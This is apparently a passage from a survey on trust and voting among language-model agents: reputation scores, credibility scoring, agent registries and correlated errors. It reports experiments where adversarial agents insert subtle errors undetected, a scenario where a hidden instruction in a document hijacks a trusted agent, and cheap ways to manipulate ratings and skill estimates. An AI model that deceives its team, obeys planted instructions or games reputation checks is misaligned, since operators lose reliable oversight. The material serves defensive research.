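One response is to give recent conduct more weight. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a scheme called ARRep that multiplies the weight of each experience by a factor λ whenever a newer one arrives. If λ = 0.8 and a peer sends 20 real files and then five fakes, its weighted share of good conduct falls to 0.33, while a plain average would be 0.80. But the fakes also lose weight over time. After five more real files the score is back at 0.78, so a patient attacker can alternate between sending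 real files to regain trust and sending fakes.

### What EigenTrust assumes

EigenTrust's good results rest on five assumptions:

- The downloader can tell a real file from a fake. Someone who plays a song soon hears whether it is the right one, so each honest rating records the result of an external check. If people could not tell, the scores would measure how convincing a peer's files were.
- Conduct is stable from one upload to the next.
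- Peers that send good files also give honest ratings. The spies in the simulation did the first and not the second.
- Quality is one-dimensional. The simulated files belonged to 20 categories, but each peer had a single score, so a peer with excellent music and broken software would receive requests for both.
- Some peers deserve trust from the start, and whoever sets up the network can identify them.

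The first is the easiest to overlook, because for music it costs almost nothing to satisfy.

### Expected harm and guaranteed agreement

In the simulations of EigenTrust, most downloads were real even when attackers outnumbered honest peers. The one-third bound doesn't apply here because the peers never have to make a decision together. Two honest peers that want the same song can get it from different sources, and a peer that receives a fake can delete it and try again.

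EigenTrust lowers the expected number of fakes but doesn't guarantee that any particular download is genuine. If 10% of downloads are fake, someone who downloads 20 files has an 88% chance of getting at least one fake. People can tolerate that when a fake wastes only a few minutes. But a group deciding whether a service account may change a live system decides only once, and may not be able to undo the damage from a wrong decision.

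Some later reputation systems come with proofs. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes one that limits the harm each malicious user can do, even under very pessimistic assumptions about the other users. The guarantee holds separately for every group of honest users, including groups with incompatible tastes, so it limits what honest users lose without requiring them to reach the same decisions.

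## The view that reputation scores carry over to language-model agents

Byzantine agreement protocols need a limit on f before they start, and He and Yu's quorum rules need two further limits on honest mistakes. A reputation system is instead meant to identify which agents to trust. The group answers questions, finds out which answers were good, and gives more weight to the agents that supplied them. A reliable minority can then outvote a faulty majority. For example, two reliable agents with weights of 0.9 each outvote three faulty ones with weights of 0.3 each, by 1.8 to 0.9.

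The one-third bound does not rule out reputation scores for language-model agents, because it applies when honest agents can use only the messages they get from other agents. A reputation system also has feedback on past answers and often a trusted program that keeps the scores. An operator who runs the same agents on thousands of tasks collects a lot of evidence about them, and a protocol that only assumes a fixed maximum number of faulty agents, f, does not use that evidence.

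### Credibility scoring for a team

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. For each question, the system works as follows:

1. Each agent drafts an answer, exchanges messages with the agents it has links to, and may revise its answer.
2. A coordinator, which is a language model that the operator trusts, reads the answers and the credibility scores and writes the team's answer.
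3. A judge, usually a stronger model, compares the team's answer with a reference answer or a standard of quality. It gives the team a reward r between −1 and 1.
4. The judge also reads the agents' messages and estimates how much each one contributed to the team's answer.
5. The system updates each agent's score:

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × r)

Here η sets how fast scores change. If η is 0.1, an agent with a score of 0.5 that contributed 0.4 to a wrong answer falls to 0.48. Contribution measures influence, so an agent that argued for the right answer but failed to persuade the others should lose little of its score.

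When agents do not talk to one another, the operator can replace the judge in step 4 with a formula for the Shapley value, the average change in reward from adding an agent's answer to each possible subset of the others. Five agents have 32 subsets, and the number doubles with every new agent. If the agents talk, the operator would have to run each subset as a separate team, so Ebrahimi and colleagues use the judge in that case.

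The printed examples show how rough the judge's estimates can be. In one, the team answered C when the correct answer was D. An agent that had supported C throughout kept its score. Another agent had switched to D by the end, but its score fell from 0.4711 to 0.4688 because the judge assigned it more of the blame for the mistake.

### Teams with an adversarial majority

The main experiments used five agents running the same small model. Two tried to answer correctly, and three had instructions to insert subtle errors without being detected. The table gives the percentage of questions the team got right, first without credibility scores and then with them. The agents were connected either by six random links or in a chain with the most credible agents first.

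| Model and links | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MMLU (mathematics and statistics) | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, random | 39.5 → 47.5 | 20.5 → 35.5 | 1 → 52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chain | 23 → 43 | 28 → 44 | 64 → 84 |
| Mistral 7B, random | 6 → 12 | 12 → 21 | 72 → 86 |
| Mistral 7B, chain | 2 → 13 | 26 → 32 | 84 → 77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 65 → 75.5 | 17.5 → 43 | 42 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chain | 50 → 60 | 42 → 52 | 85 → 90 |

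The scores helped in 17 of these 18 comparisons. They also helped when four of the five agents were adversaries. In one test on MMLU, accuracy with the scores stayed within two points of 31% whether the team had one adversary or four, while accuracy without them never passed 24%. But guessing would get 25%, because MMLU questions have four options.

On GSM8K, simple majority voting beat credibility scoring even though most of the agents were adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer, either to hide or because the other agents had persuaded them. A team with three adversaries did not always have three wrong answers, so the experiments do not cleanly test whether learned weights can overcome a wrong majority.

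In the two rounds printed in full, simply adding up the scores would not have let the two highest-scoring agents outweigh the other three. The top two scores total about 0.94 in one round and 1.00 in the other, while the remaining three total 1.30 and 1.22. The coordinator can still favour a credible agent because it reads the answers as well as the scores. Learning also takes time. If each reliable agent gains 1% per question and each adversary loses 1%, two reliable agents need 21 questions to outweigh three adversaries.

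The method depends heavily on the judge. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as judge, Qwen2.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. On programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded programs that did not work, although it had a reference solution and a set of tests. Running the tests would have given a reliable reward. On a sample of 50 problems, a single agent solved 32% before any discussion, while the teams with credibility scores solved 16% in a chain and 12% with random links.

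Each round also takes two calls to the judge. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that an operator with a judge that good might do better to give it the task directly.

### RepuNet and cooperation

Reputation can also change how agents behave, because an agent that expects others to remember a betrayal has a reason not to commit one. Ren, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), using a system called RepuNet and 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some public-spirited and others selfish.

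After each encounter, an agent writes short descriptions of its partner's reputation and its own, each with a score from −1 to 1. It can also gossip about the partner to other agents, and it decides whether to stay in contact with the partner. The model makes all these decisions from prompts, without a formula.

The agents played three games. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as Friedman and Resnick's game between strangers. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, who could break their agreement on how to divide the proceeds. The table shows the rate of cooperation at the end.

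| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation made a large difference, but gossip added only two to four points. One likely reason is that about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so agents seldom learned about bad partners from it.

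These games suit reputation well because a player can see whether its partner cooperated. The results support using reputation to discourage selfishness, but they do not show that agents can build accurate reputations for being right.

### Public agent registries

Reputation matters most between parties that don't know each other, and language-model agents can now find such parties through public registries. The largest registries follow ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October.

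Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a working address for a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
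| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of raising an agent's average rating above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. This evidence is circumstantial, since unrelated people can share a funder, but reviewers in the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels.

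Manipulation is cheap because almost anyone can rate an agent without having used it, and the standard's built-in summary is a plain average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one further rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. Restricting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would stop that attack, but the median agent has so few ratings that one more perfect score is enough to lift it above 90.

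Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, requiring proof of payment and limiting the influence of each source of funds. ERC-8004 leaves such defences to outside services, so the registries show what happens to open ratings without EigenTrust's protections and don't test how well EigenTrust would do.

AgentValve limits losses instead of producing an accurate score. Each agent extends a fixed amount of credit to others it trusts. A payment requires enough unused credit connecting the payer to the recipient, and it reserves that credit. A good or neutral report from the payer releases the credit, and a bad report uses it up permanently. If honest agents have extended a total of 20 to an attacker's identities, those honest agents can have at most 20 at risk at any time. This fixes the weakness of ordinary maximum flow, which lets every Sybil draw on the same trust separately.

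The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 Sybils, and approving a common payment cost $0.04 to $0.21. But like EigenTrust, AgentValve needs some trusted agents at the start. It also needs payers that recognise bad work, because a payer fooled by a wrong answer will report success and release the credit for the next payment.

### Ratings of answers instead of songs

A wrong answer can be much harder to notice than a fake song. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays another to summarise a contract's clauses on who must compensate whom. The summary is fluent and well organised but gets the parties wrong, and nothing in the exchange reveals the error. If the client rates it highly, the rating measures how convincing the summary was.

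Individual agents are also harder to score when they answer as a group. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, point out that users see only a debating group's final answer, so their feedback does not show which agents helped and which did harm. Credibility scoring therefore needs a judge to divide the reward among the agents.

An agent's record also covers only the kinds of work it has done. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of one agent with 500 debugging tasks and a 92% success rate, and another with 30 expert-reviewed security audits and an 85% success rate. A single score favours the first agent even for a security audit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that an agent can also raise its score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Several designs, including *TrustFlow* (2026) and a version of EigenTrust in *Distributed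 General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), therefore keep separate scores for different subjects.

How much this helps depends on the agents and the tasks. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, compared 14 agents on tasks in seven phone and computer apps. Choosing the best agent for each app, instead of the best one overall, raised the success rate from 48.8% to 54.2%. The gain was modest partly because agents that did well in one app tended to do well in others. It may be larger for tasks that have less in common, such as arithmetic and law.

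Separate scores leave little evidence for each skill, so a system may borrow evidence from related skills, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose the system counts each note-taking task as a tenth of a phone task. An honest agent with 24 phone tasks at 80% and 24 perfect note-taking tasks gets an estimated phone score of

(24 × 0.8 + 2.4 × 1.0) / (24 + 2.4) = 0.82

An attacker that has done one note-taking task perfectly and no phone tasks scores 0.1 / 0.1 = 1.0, so the system sends it the phone work. In Xia and Wang's test of this attack, the shortfall in competence rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every result was genuine, so checking ratings for lies would not have helped. The effective defence was to stop borrowing evidence from other skills for agents that had never attempted the target skill, although an attacker can get round this with some extra effort.

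A record is useful only if the agent that earned it also does the next task. A provider can replace the model behind an identity with a cheaper one and keep its reputation score. Mittal suggests discarding old evidence whenever the model changes, but if the provider hides the change, only new tests can reveal it. ERC-8004 also attaches ratings to transferable identities, so someone can buy a good record.

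An attacker may not need to own the agent, because language-model agents read documents and web pages, and an instruction hidden in one of these can take over an agent that has always been reliable. The attacker then uses a reputation that someone else earned, whereas camouflaged attackers in the EigenTrust simulations had to earn their own. This makes the agents with the highest scores the most valuable targets.

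### How shared mistakes raise reputation

The last problem can arise without an attacker. Some systems already apply EigenTrust to agents' opinions of one another. *EigenBench* (2025) uses it to combine language models' judgements of one another's answers, and *Deliberative Curation* (2026) applies it to a measure of how often agents agree on the outcomes of reviews, weighted by the quality of those outcomes.

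Suppose five agents answer 100 questions. A, B and C come from one model family and always give the same answer, which is right 70 times. D and E come from two other families and are each right 80 times. Errors are independent across families, and agents from different families never give the same wrong answer. Each agent honestly approves answers that match its own and disapproves of the rest.

A and B agree on all 100 questions, so each gives the other a count of 100. A and D agree only when both are right, which happens 56 times, so they give each other 56 − 44 = 12. D and E agree 64 times and give each other 64 − 36 = 28. Each member of the family therefore gives out

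100 + 100 + 12 + 12 = 224

and D and E each give out

12 + 12 + 12 + 28 = 64

Because the two agents in each pair give each other the same count, the agents' EigenTrust scores are proportional to these totals, which add up to 3 × 224 + 2 × 64 = 800. A, B and C get 224/800 = 0.28 each, and D and E get 0.08 each. The family holds 84% of the trust, although its members are the least accurate agents and none of them has lied.

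Making D the only pre-trusted agent does not solve this. If a tenth of all trust returns to D in every round, the family still ends up with 72% of the trust.

In this group, the family would also decide a majority vote, because it has three of the five votes. The scores do more harm in a larger group. With two more agents like D and E, the family has only three of the seven votes but still holds 61% of the trust. If every agent has one vote, the other four can overrule the family when all four are right, and the group gets at least 82 questions right. Weighting votes by trust lets the family decide every answer, and the group gets 70 right.

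### What external checks cost

The natural reply is to base the scores on external checks. An operator can give the agents a random sample of questions with known answers, or have experts check a sample of their ordinary work. A shared mistake then lowers the score of every agent that makes it. In the example with five agents, A, B and C would score about 0.7, and D and E about 0.8.

Such checks can take a lot of expert time. The operator needs about 290 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 80% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. If an expert takes ten minutes to settle each question, that is about 48 hours of work, which has to be repeated for each skill and whenever a model changes. Automated tests take much less work, where they exist. Mittal suggests that independent assessors could publish signed, reproducible test results for many clients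 to share, but this works only for abilities that are easy to retest.

Accurate scores also do not stop the family from winning the vote, because its three members have a combined weight of 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, while D and E together have 1.6. The operator also has to count the family as a single source. If the family, D and E each get one vote, at least two of the three are right on about 86 questions.

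MiniRep takes weaker versions of both precautions. It limits the combined weight of agents that run the same model, and it uses a small language model to check each answer before the vote. In tests with ten agents, three of them malicious, it averaged 62.0% on mathematics problems under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. Its lead was almost the same without an attack, at 66.8% to 59.3%, so most of the advantage probably came from choosing better answers in general. Zhang and colleagues assume that the system knows which model each agent runs, but a provider could misreport this.

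MiniRep was tested against attackers that built up a good reputation before turning malicious. On programming tasks, it beat the best alternative in five of eight such tests, tied in two and lost in one. Each test had 100 tasks, and MiniRep won by one to three tasks.

Random checks are poor protection against an agent that acts maliciously only once. If an operator checks 5% of answers, a single corrupted answer has a 95% chance of going unchecked. Over thousands of small tasks, the operator can still learn from the checks which agents are usually reliable. But when a group of agents decides whether to give a service account access to a live system, the operator would need to check that decision itself.

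## How strongly model errors are correlated, and what that does to voting

Shared mistakes can defeat both quorum rules and reputation scores. The one-third bound still holds when errors are correlated, because it already allows the f faulty members to collude, but correlated errors make it less safe to assume that f is small. An operator who sets f = 2 for a group of seven is predicting that no more than two agents will fail at once, and usually bases that prediction on how often each agent fails by itself.

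Suppose a cautious designer counts every wrong answer as a fault, and each of the seven agents is wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, the chance that at most two are wrong is

0.9⁷ + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 21 × 0.1² × 0.9⁵ = 0.974

If seven agents each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, the group exceeds its limit of f = 2 faulty agents on 2.6% of questions. If the agents are copies that always answer alike, they are all wrong together, so the group exceeds its limit on 10% of questions. Enlarging the group to 13, which allows f = 4, cuts the rate for independent agents to 0.6% but leaves the rate for copies at 10%.

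A group of seven can therefore tolerate two attackers who plan every message together, but not three well-meaning agents with the same blind spot. No change to the protocol corrects a misjudged f, so the operator has to find out how often several agents fail together. He and Yu's separate budgets for honest mistakes, e and u, depend on the same information.

### Independent programs that failed together

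Castro and Liskov recommended giving replicas different software so that they would fail independently. Engineers had earlier hoped for the same from N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program from one specification and a voter takes the majority output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and the researchers ran them on a million test inputs.

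Each version was extremely reliable by itself, but Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in a later analysis of the faults that several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one in a million. The experiment showed that a designer cannot rely on this multiplication even when the programmers work separately, since people who never meet can still find the same part of a problem hard.

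Language models are less independent of one another than those programs, because companies train them on overlapping text with similar methods, and some build their models on the same open base model.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, averaged across pairs, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

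Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models' errors more alike. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on errors rose by about 13.5 points. If an operator replaces two weak models with two strong ones from different companies, the new pair's remaining mistakes may therefore be more alike.

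Choosing models from different companies also doesn't guarantee independent errors. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

These rates measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Two accurate models may give the same wrong answer to most of the questions they both miss, yet miss very few. The comparison with random choice also assumes that all wrong options are equally plausible, but a well-written test usually includes one that is more plausible than the rest. Shared errors affect a vote in much the same way whether the models or the question caused them. An error in the answer key does matter, because the models marked wrong for giving the same answer are then correct.

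Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best model alone on 90.5%.

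Manrique and colleagues' results seem more mixed than their conclusion that voting does not help because the models fail together. The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy. The vote scored almost ten points higher, and only four models beat it. Correlation still lowered the vote's accuracy considerably, since 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have produced a correct majority on at least 98% of the questions.

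### Judges that share the mistakes they mark

Correlated errors also distort the scores models give one another, which matters for reputation systems that use a model as judge. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and often overrated those from its own company most.

A judge that shares a model's errors can overstate that model's accuracy. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the judge is right on 80 and the model under test on 70, with both right on 65 and both wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong option on nine of those 15, the judge marks 65 + 9 = 74 answers as correct, four more than the model got right. A model that is better than its judge has the opposite problem, because the judge marks it wrong on questions that only the model answered correctly.

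Judges may also prefer text from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), every model family tested received more support from a judge of the same family than from other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for measured differences in quality. Controlling for how predictable the wording was to the judge reduced the estimated effect by 61%. A vote among judges from one family would add up this preference instead of cancelling it.

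### Effective votes

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlation into a number of votes. Mark each agent 1 on a question if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let r be the ordinary correlation between two agents' marks, averaged over all pairs. If v is the variance of one agent's marks, the average of N independent marks has variance v/N. With correlation r, the variance is

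v × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

Setting this equal to the variance for M independent agents, v/M, gives the number of effective votes:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, M approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. If r is 0.4, any number of agents is worth at most 2.5 independent ones by this measure.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

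9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

All nine panel members were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those 51, they all chose the same wrong label. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions, against about 94% for a simulated panel with the same individual error patterns but independent votes. More elaborate vote weighting narrowed such gaps by at most 11%, even when the weights used the correct answers.

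Ambiguous sentences, on which people also disagree, seem to account for only a small part of this overlap. Differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained 7% to 14% of the shortfall on this dataset. The corresponding number of effective votes for human annotators was 5.79.

The number of effective votes does not determine whether a panel is worth using, partly because members differ in accuracy as well as in what they get wrong. Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three datasets, by as much as 6.5 points. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online shopping, the panel outperformed every member, although its 21 combinations of model and prompt amounted to only 2.6 effective votes, nearly the same number as Kohli's panel.

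An operator also cannot substitute the number of effective votes for n in the one-third bound, because pairwise correlations do not determine how often more than f agents fail together, as the earlier example of three agents showed.

### The error floor

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the error rate that remains however many correlated models vote on a true-or-false question. They give each model a hidden score on each question:

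Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

U is the same for every model and measures how easy the question is for models in general, while each model has its own ξ. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A model answers wrongly when its hidden score Z falls below a cutoff, which is set so that the model is right with probability α. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between two models' hidden scores.

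With endlessly many models, the private parts cancel out and U alone decides the vote. The majority is wrong whenever U is below the cutoff divided by √ρ, which happens with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. Take models that are each right 80% of the time, with a latent correlation of 0.5. Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, dividing by 0.71 gives −1.19, and Φ(−1.19) is 0.117. One such model errs on 20% of questions, and endlessly many of them still err on about 12%. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers would do better under these assumptions.

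The ordinary correlation r is smaller than the latent correlation ρ. The table shows how the two correspond for models that are each right 80% of the time.

| Latent correlation ρ | Matching ordinary correlation r | Upper limit on effective votes | Error rate of endless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 9.5 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 3.4 | 11.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 17.3% |

Mixing up the ordinary and latent correlations causes large mistakes. Putting 0.29 into the formula for the floor would give an error rate of 6%, about half the correct figure. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) describes making this mistake in an earlier version of a study of 67 models. The models seemed to fail together 32 times as often as the formula predicted with the ordinary correlation, but 2.5 times as often with the latent correlation.

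Measured latent correlations between models' errors are high. Turkmen and colleagues turned medical exam questions into true-or-false statements and found an average correlation of 0.55 among 12 models, with roughly 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. On general-knowledge questions, the correlations were about 0.8 among OpenAI's models and 0.6 to 0.7 between families. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, the average was 0.90. On the medical questions, the best group of five models erred 16.3% of the time and the best single model about 17%, so using five models instead of one lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point.

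Correlation also weakens a chain of checks in which every checker must approve. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out a case where half the proposed answers are wrong, each checker on its own catches 70% of errors, and checkers never reject a right answer. If the checkers were independent, 99.8% of the answers that pass five checks would be right. With a correlation of 0.3 between two checkers' verdicts on a wrong answer, only 95.3% would be right, which is about 20 times as many wrong answers among those approved. This happens because the errors that reach later checkers tend to be the ones that are hardest to spot. The second checker catches only 49% of the errors it sees, and the fifth catches 26%. These figures come from an assumed distribution, not measurements of real checkers, but the mechanism applies whenever some errors are harder to spot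 than others.

### Polling the same models more often

If no external check is available, an operator might hope to make up for it by asking more times. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, whose polls of five models found no consistent gain from voting, used openly available models from three families, ranging from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Their 25 answers per question cost 25 times as much as one, and they also pooled the answers of all five models into 125 votes. The questions came from four sets:

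- 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge
- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
- 100 commonsense questions from Com2Sense
- 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended

The table compares the average accuracy of a single answer with that of a majority vote over 25 answers from the same model.

| Model | HLE, single | HLE, majority of 25 | BoolQ, single | BoolQ, majority of 25 |
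|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3% | 28.7% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 10.1% | 11.7% | 74.0% | 79.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 11.7% | 8.7% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2% | 25.1% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% | 20.2% | 69.9% | 69.9% |

Weighting votes by the models' stated confidence did not help consistently either, and on the forecasting questions every method did about as well as a coin toss. Another rule chooses the answer that is more popular than the voters predicted, which can find the correct answer when only a minority knows it. Reversing this rule gave the right answer 80% of the time on HLE but did no better than chance on the other sets. An operator who did not have the correct answers could not know when to reverse it.

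Repeatedly polling the same model does little because a majority vote reinforces the model's leaning, whether right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on some questions and the wrong answer 60% of the time on others. A majority of 25 answers follows the model's leaning 85% of the time. If the model leans the right way on 70% of questions, polling raises accuracy from 54% to about 64%. If the questions divide equally, accuracy stays at 50%, and if most lean the wrong way, polling lowers accuracy.

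*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that when most of a model's samples agree on a wrong answer, the agreement comes mostly from the model's stable leaning towards certain answers. Simulated answers, drawn independently from each model's usual mix of answers to a question, reproduced essentially all of this agreement for five open models. For GPT-4.1, they reproduced 81% to 93% of it on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. Taking more samples therefore mostly shows more clearly which answer the model tends to give.

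Pooling different models does not necessarily remove such leanings. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, so shared knowledge of the answers could not make the models agree, yet some pairs still agreed more often than chance would predict, with a correlation of up to 0.35.

*Consensus is Not Verification* is less decisive than its title suggests. With 100 questions, the margin of error on each accuracy figure is about eight or nine points in either direction, so the study could easily miss gains of a few points. HLE is also unusually hard for models because its creators screened out questions that leading models could answer, which partly explains why accuracy on yes-or-no questions was far below 50%. And because those questions have only two possible answers, all wrong votes go to the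 same answer instead of being split among several.

### Agreement across different models

*LLMs as a Jury* got a much more favourable result by asking different models once each. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. The rival methods for choosing among them included four reward models, which are trained on labelled examples to score solutions. The jury's members instead solved the problem themselves without seeing the solutions, and the most common answer won. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method chose a correct answer.

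| Method | MATH-500 (500 problems) | AIME 2024 (30) | AIME 2025 (30) | GPQA, graduate science (198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the 12 solutions | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Best reward model on each test | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 32.3 |
| Agreement across models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Perfect choice | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

Agreement did at least as well as the best reward model on every test and needed no training data. Its lead was small, only one problem on AIME 2025, and could be due to chance there and on MATH-500 and GPQA. It clearly beat the other three reward models on MATH-500. Its gain over polling one model was much larger on AIME 2024, at six problems out of 30, and asking that model 32 times did not close the gap.

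The study attributes this to less correlated errors. The average correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families. The last figure is still high, but it also helped that models that erred on the same competition mathematics problem seldom all gave the same wrong answer. Four models never all agreed on a wrong answer to an AIME problem, and did so on only 0.4% of MATH-500 problems. All four agreed on 85% of MATH-500 problems, and were right in 99.5% of those cases.

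Unanimity was a much weaker sign of a correct answer on other subjects. Unanimous answers were right 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. But the same four models together scored a surprisingly low 37% on GPQA and 46% on MMLU-Pro. The best model in Chen's study scored 85% on GPQA, and the 30 models in Kim's (2026) *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* averaged 75% on a sample of MMLU-Pro. Something in the prompts or grading may have caused many of the jury's failures, so its mathematics results deserve more weight than these.

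Whether voting works depends more on whether the models' wrong answers differ than on whether a program can check the answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that voting works in mathematics because such a check exists, but the jury had none when it chose, so their explanation cannot be complete. Wrong answers often differ when models of similar strength from different families work through a problem with many possible answers. They differ much less when one model answers repeatedly, or when models share a misconception and have only two options.

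The other condition concerns how similar the members are in accuracy. Among 4,060 groups of three models, Kim found that a majority vote beat the group's best member in only 10%. When Kim picked the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote still won in only 19% of groups. In every group, at least one member was right on more questions than the best member answered correctly alone, but two weaker members could outvote the one that was right. Choosing members for their diversity does not reliably help, because common diversity scores largely measure inaccuracy. One such score was almost perfectly correlated with the members' average error rate.

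Chen measured these effects separately. Groups of three models with unequal accuracy scored an average of ten points lower than their best member on a hard test and two points lower on an easy one. When the models were similarly accurate, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. An operator who knows which model is best at a task should usually use that model alone if accuracy is the only aim. A vote across model families is more useful when several models are about equally good or nobody knows which is best.

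### Counting joint failures

Chen counted how often every model fails on the same question, which is a more direct measure than any pairwise average. No method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those questions. On 330 problems from MATH-500, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%. The best model scored 83.6%, so choosing perfectly among the models' answers could add at most 11.2 points. On a set of 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on five.

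Such counts depend heavily on the form of the question. On 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen turned 79 GPQA questions into free-form ones by removing the options, every model got the same ten wrong. The multiple-choice result is nearly meaningless as a test of shared ignorance, because if 52 models each guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is less than one in a million.

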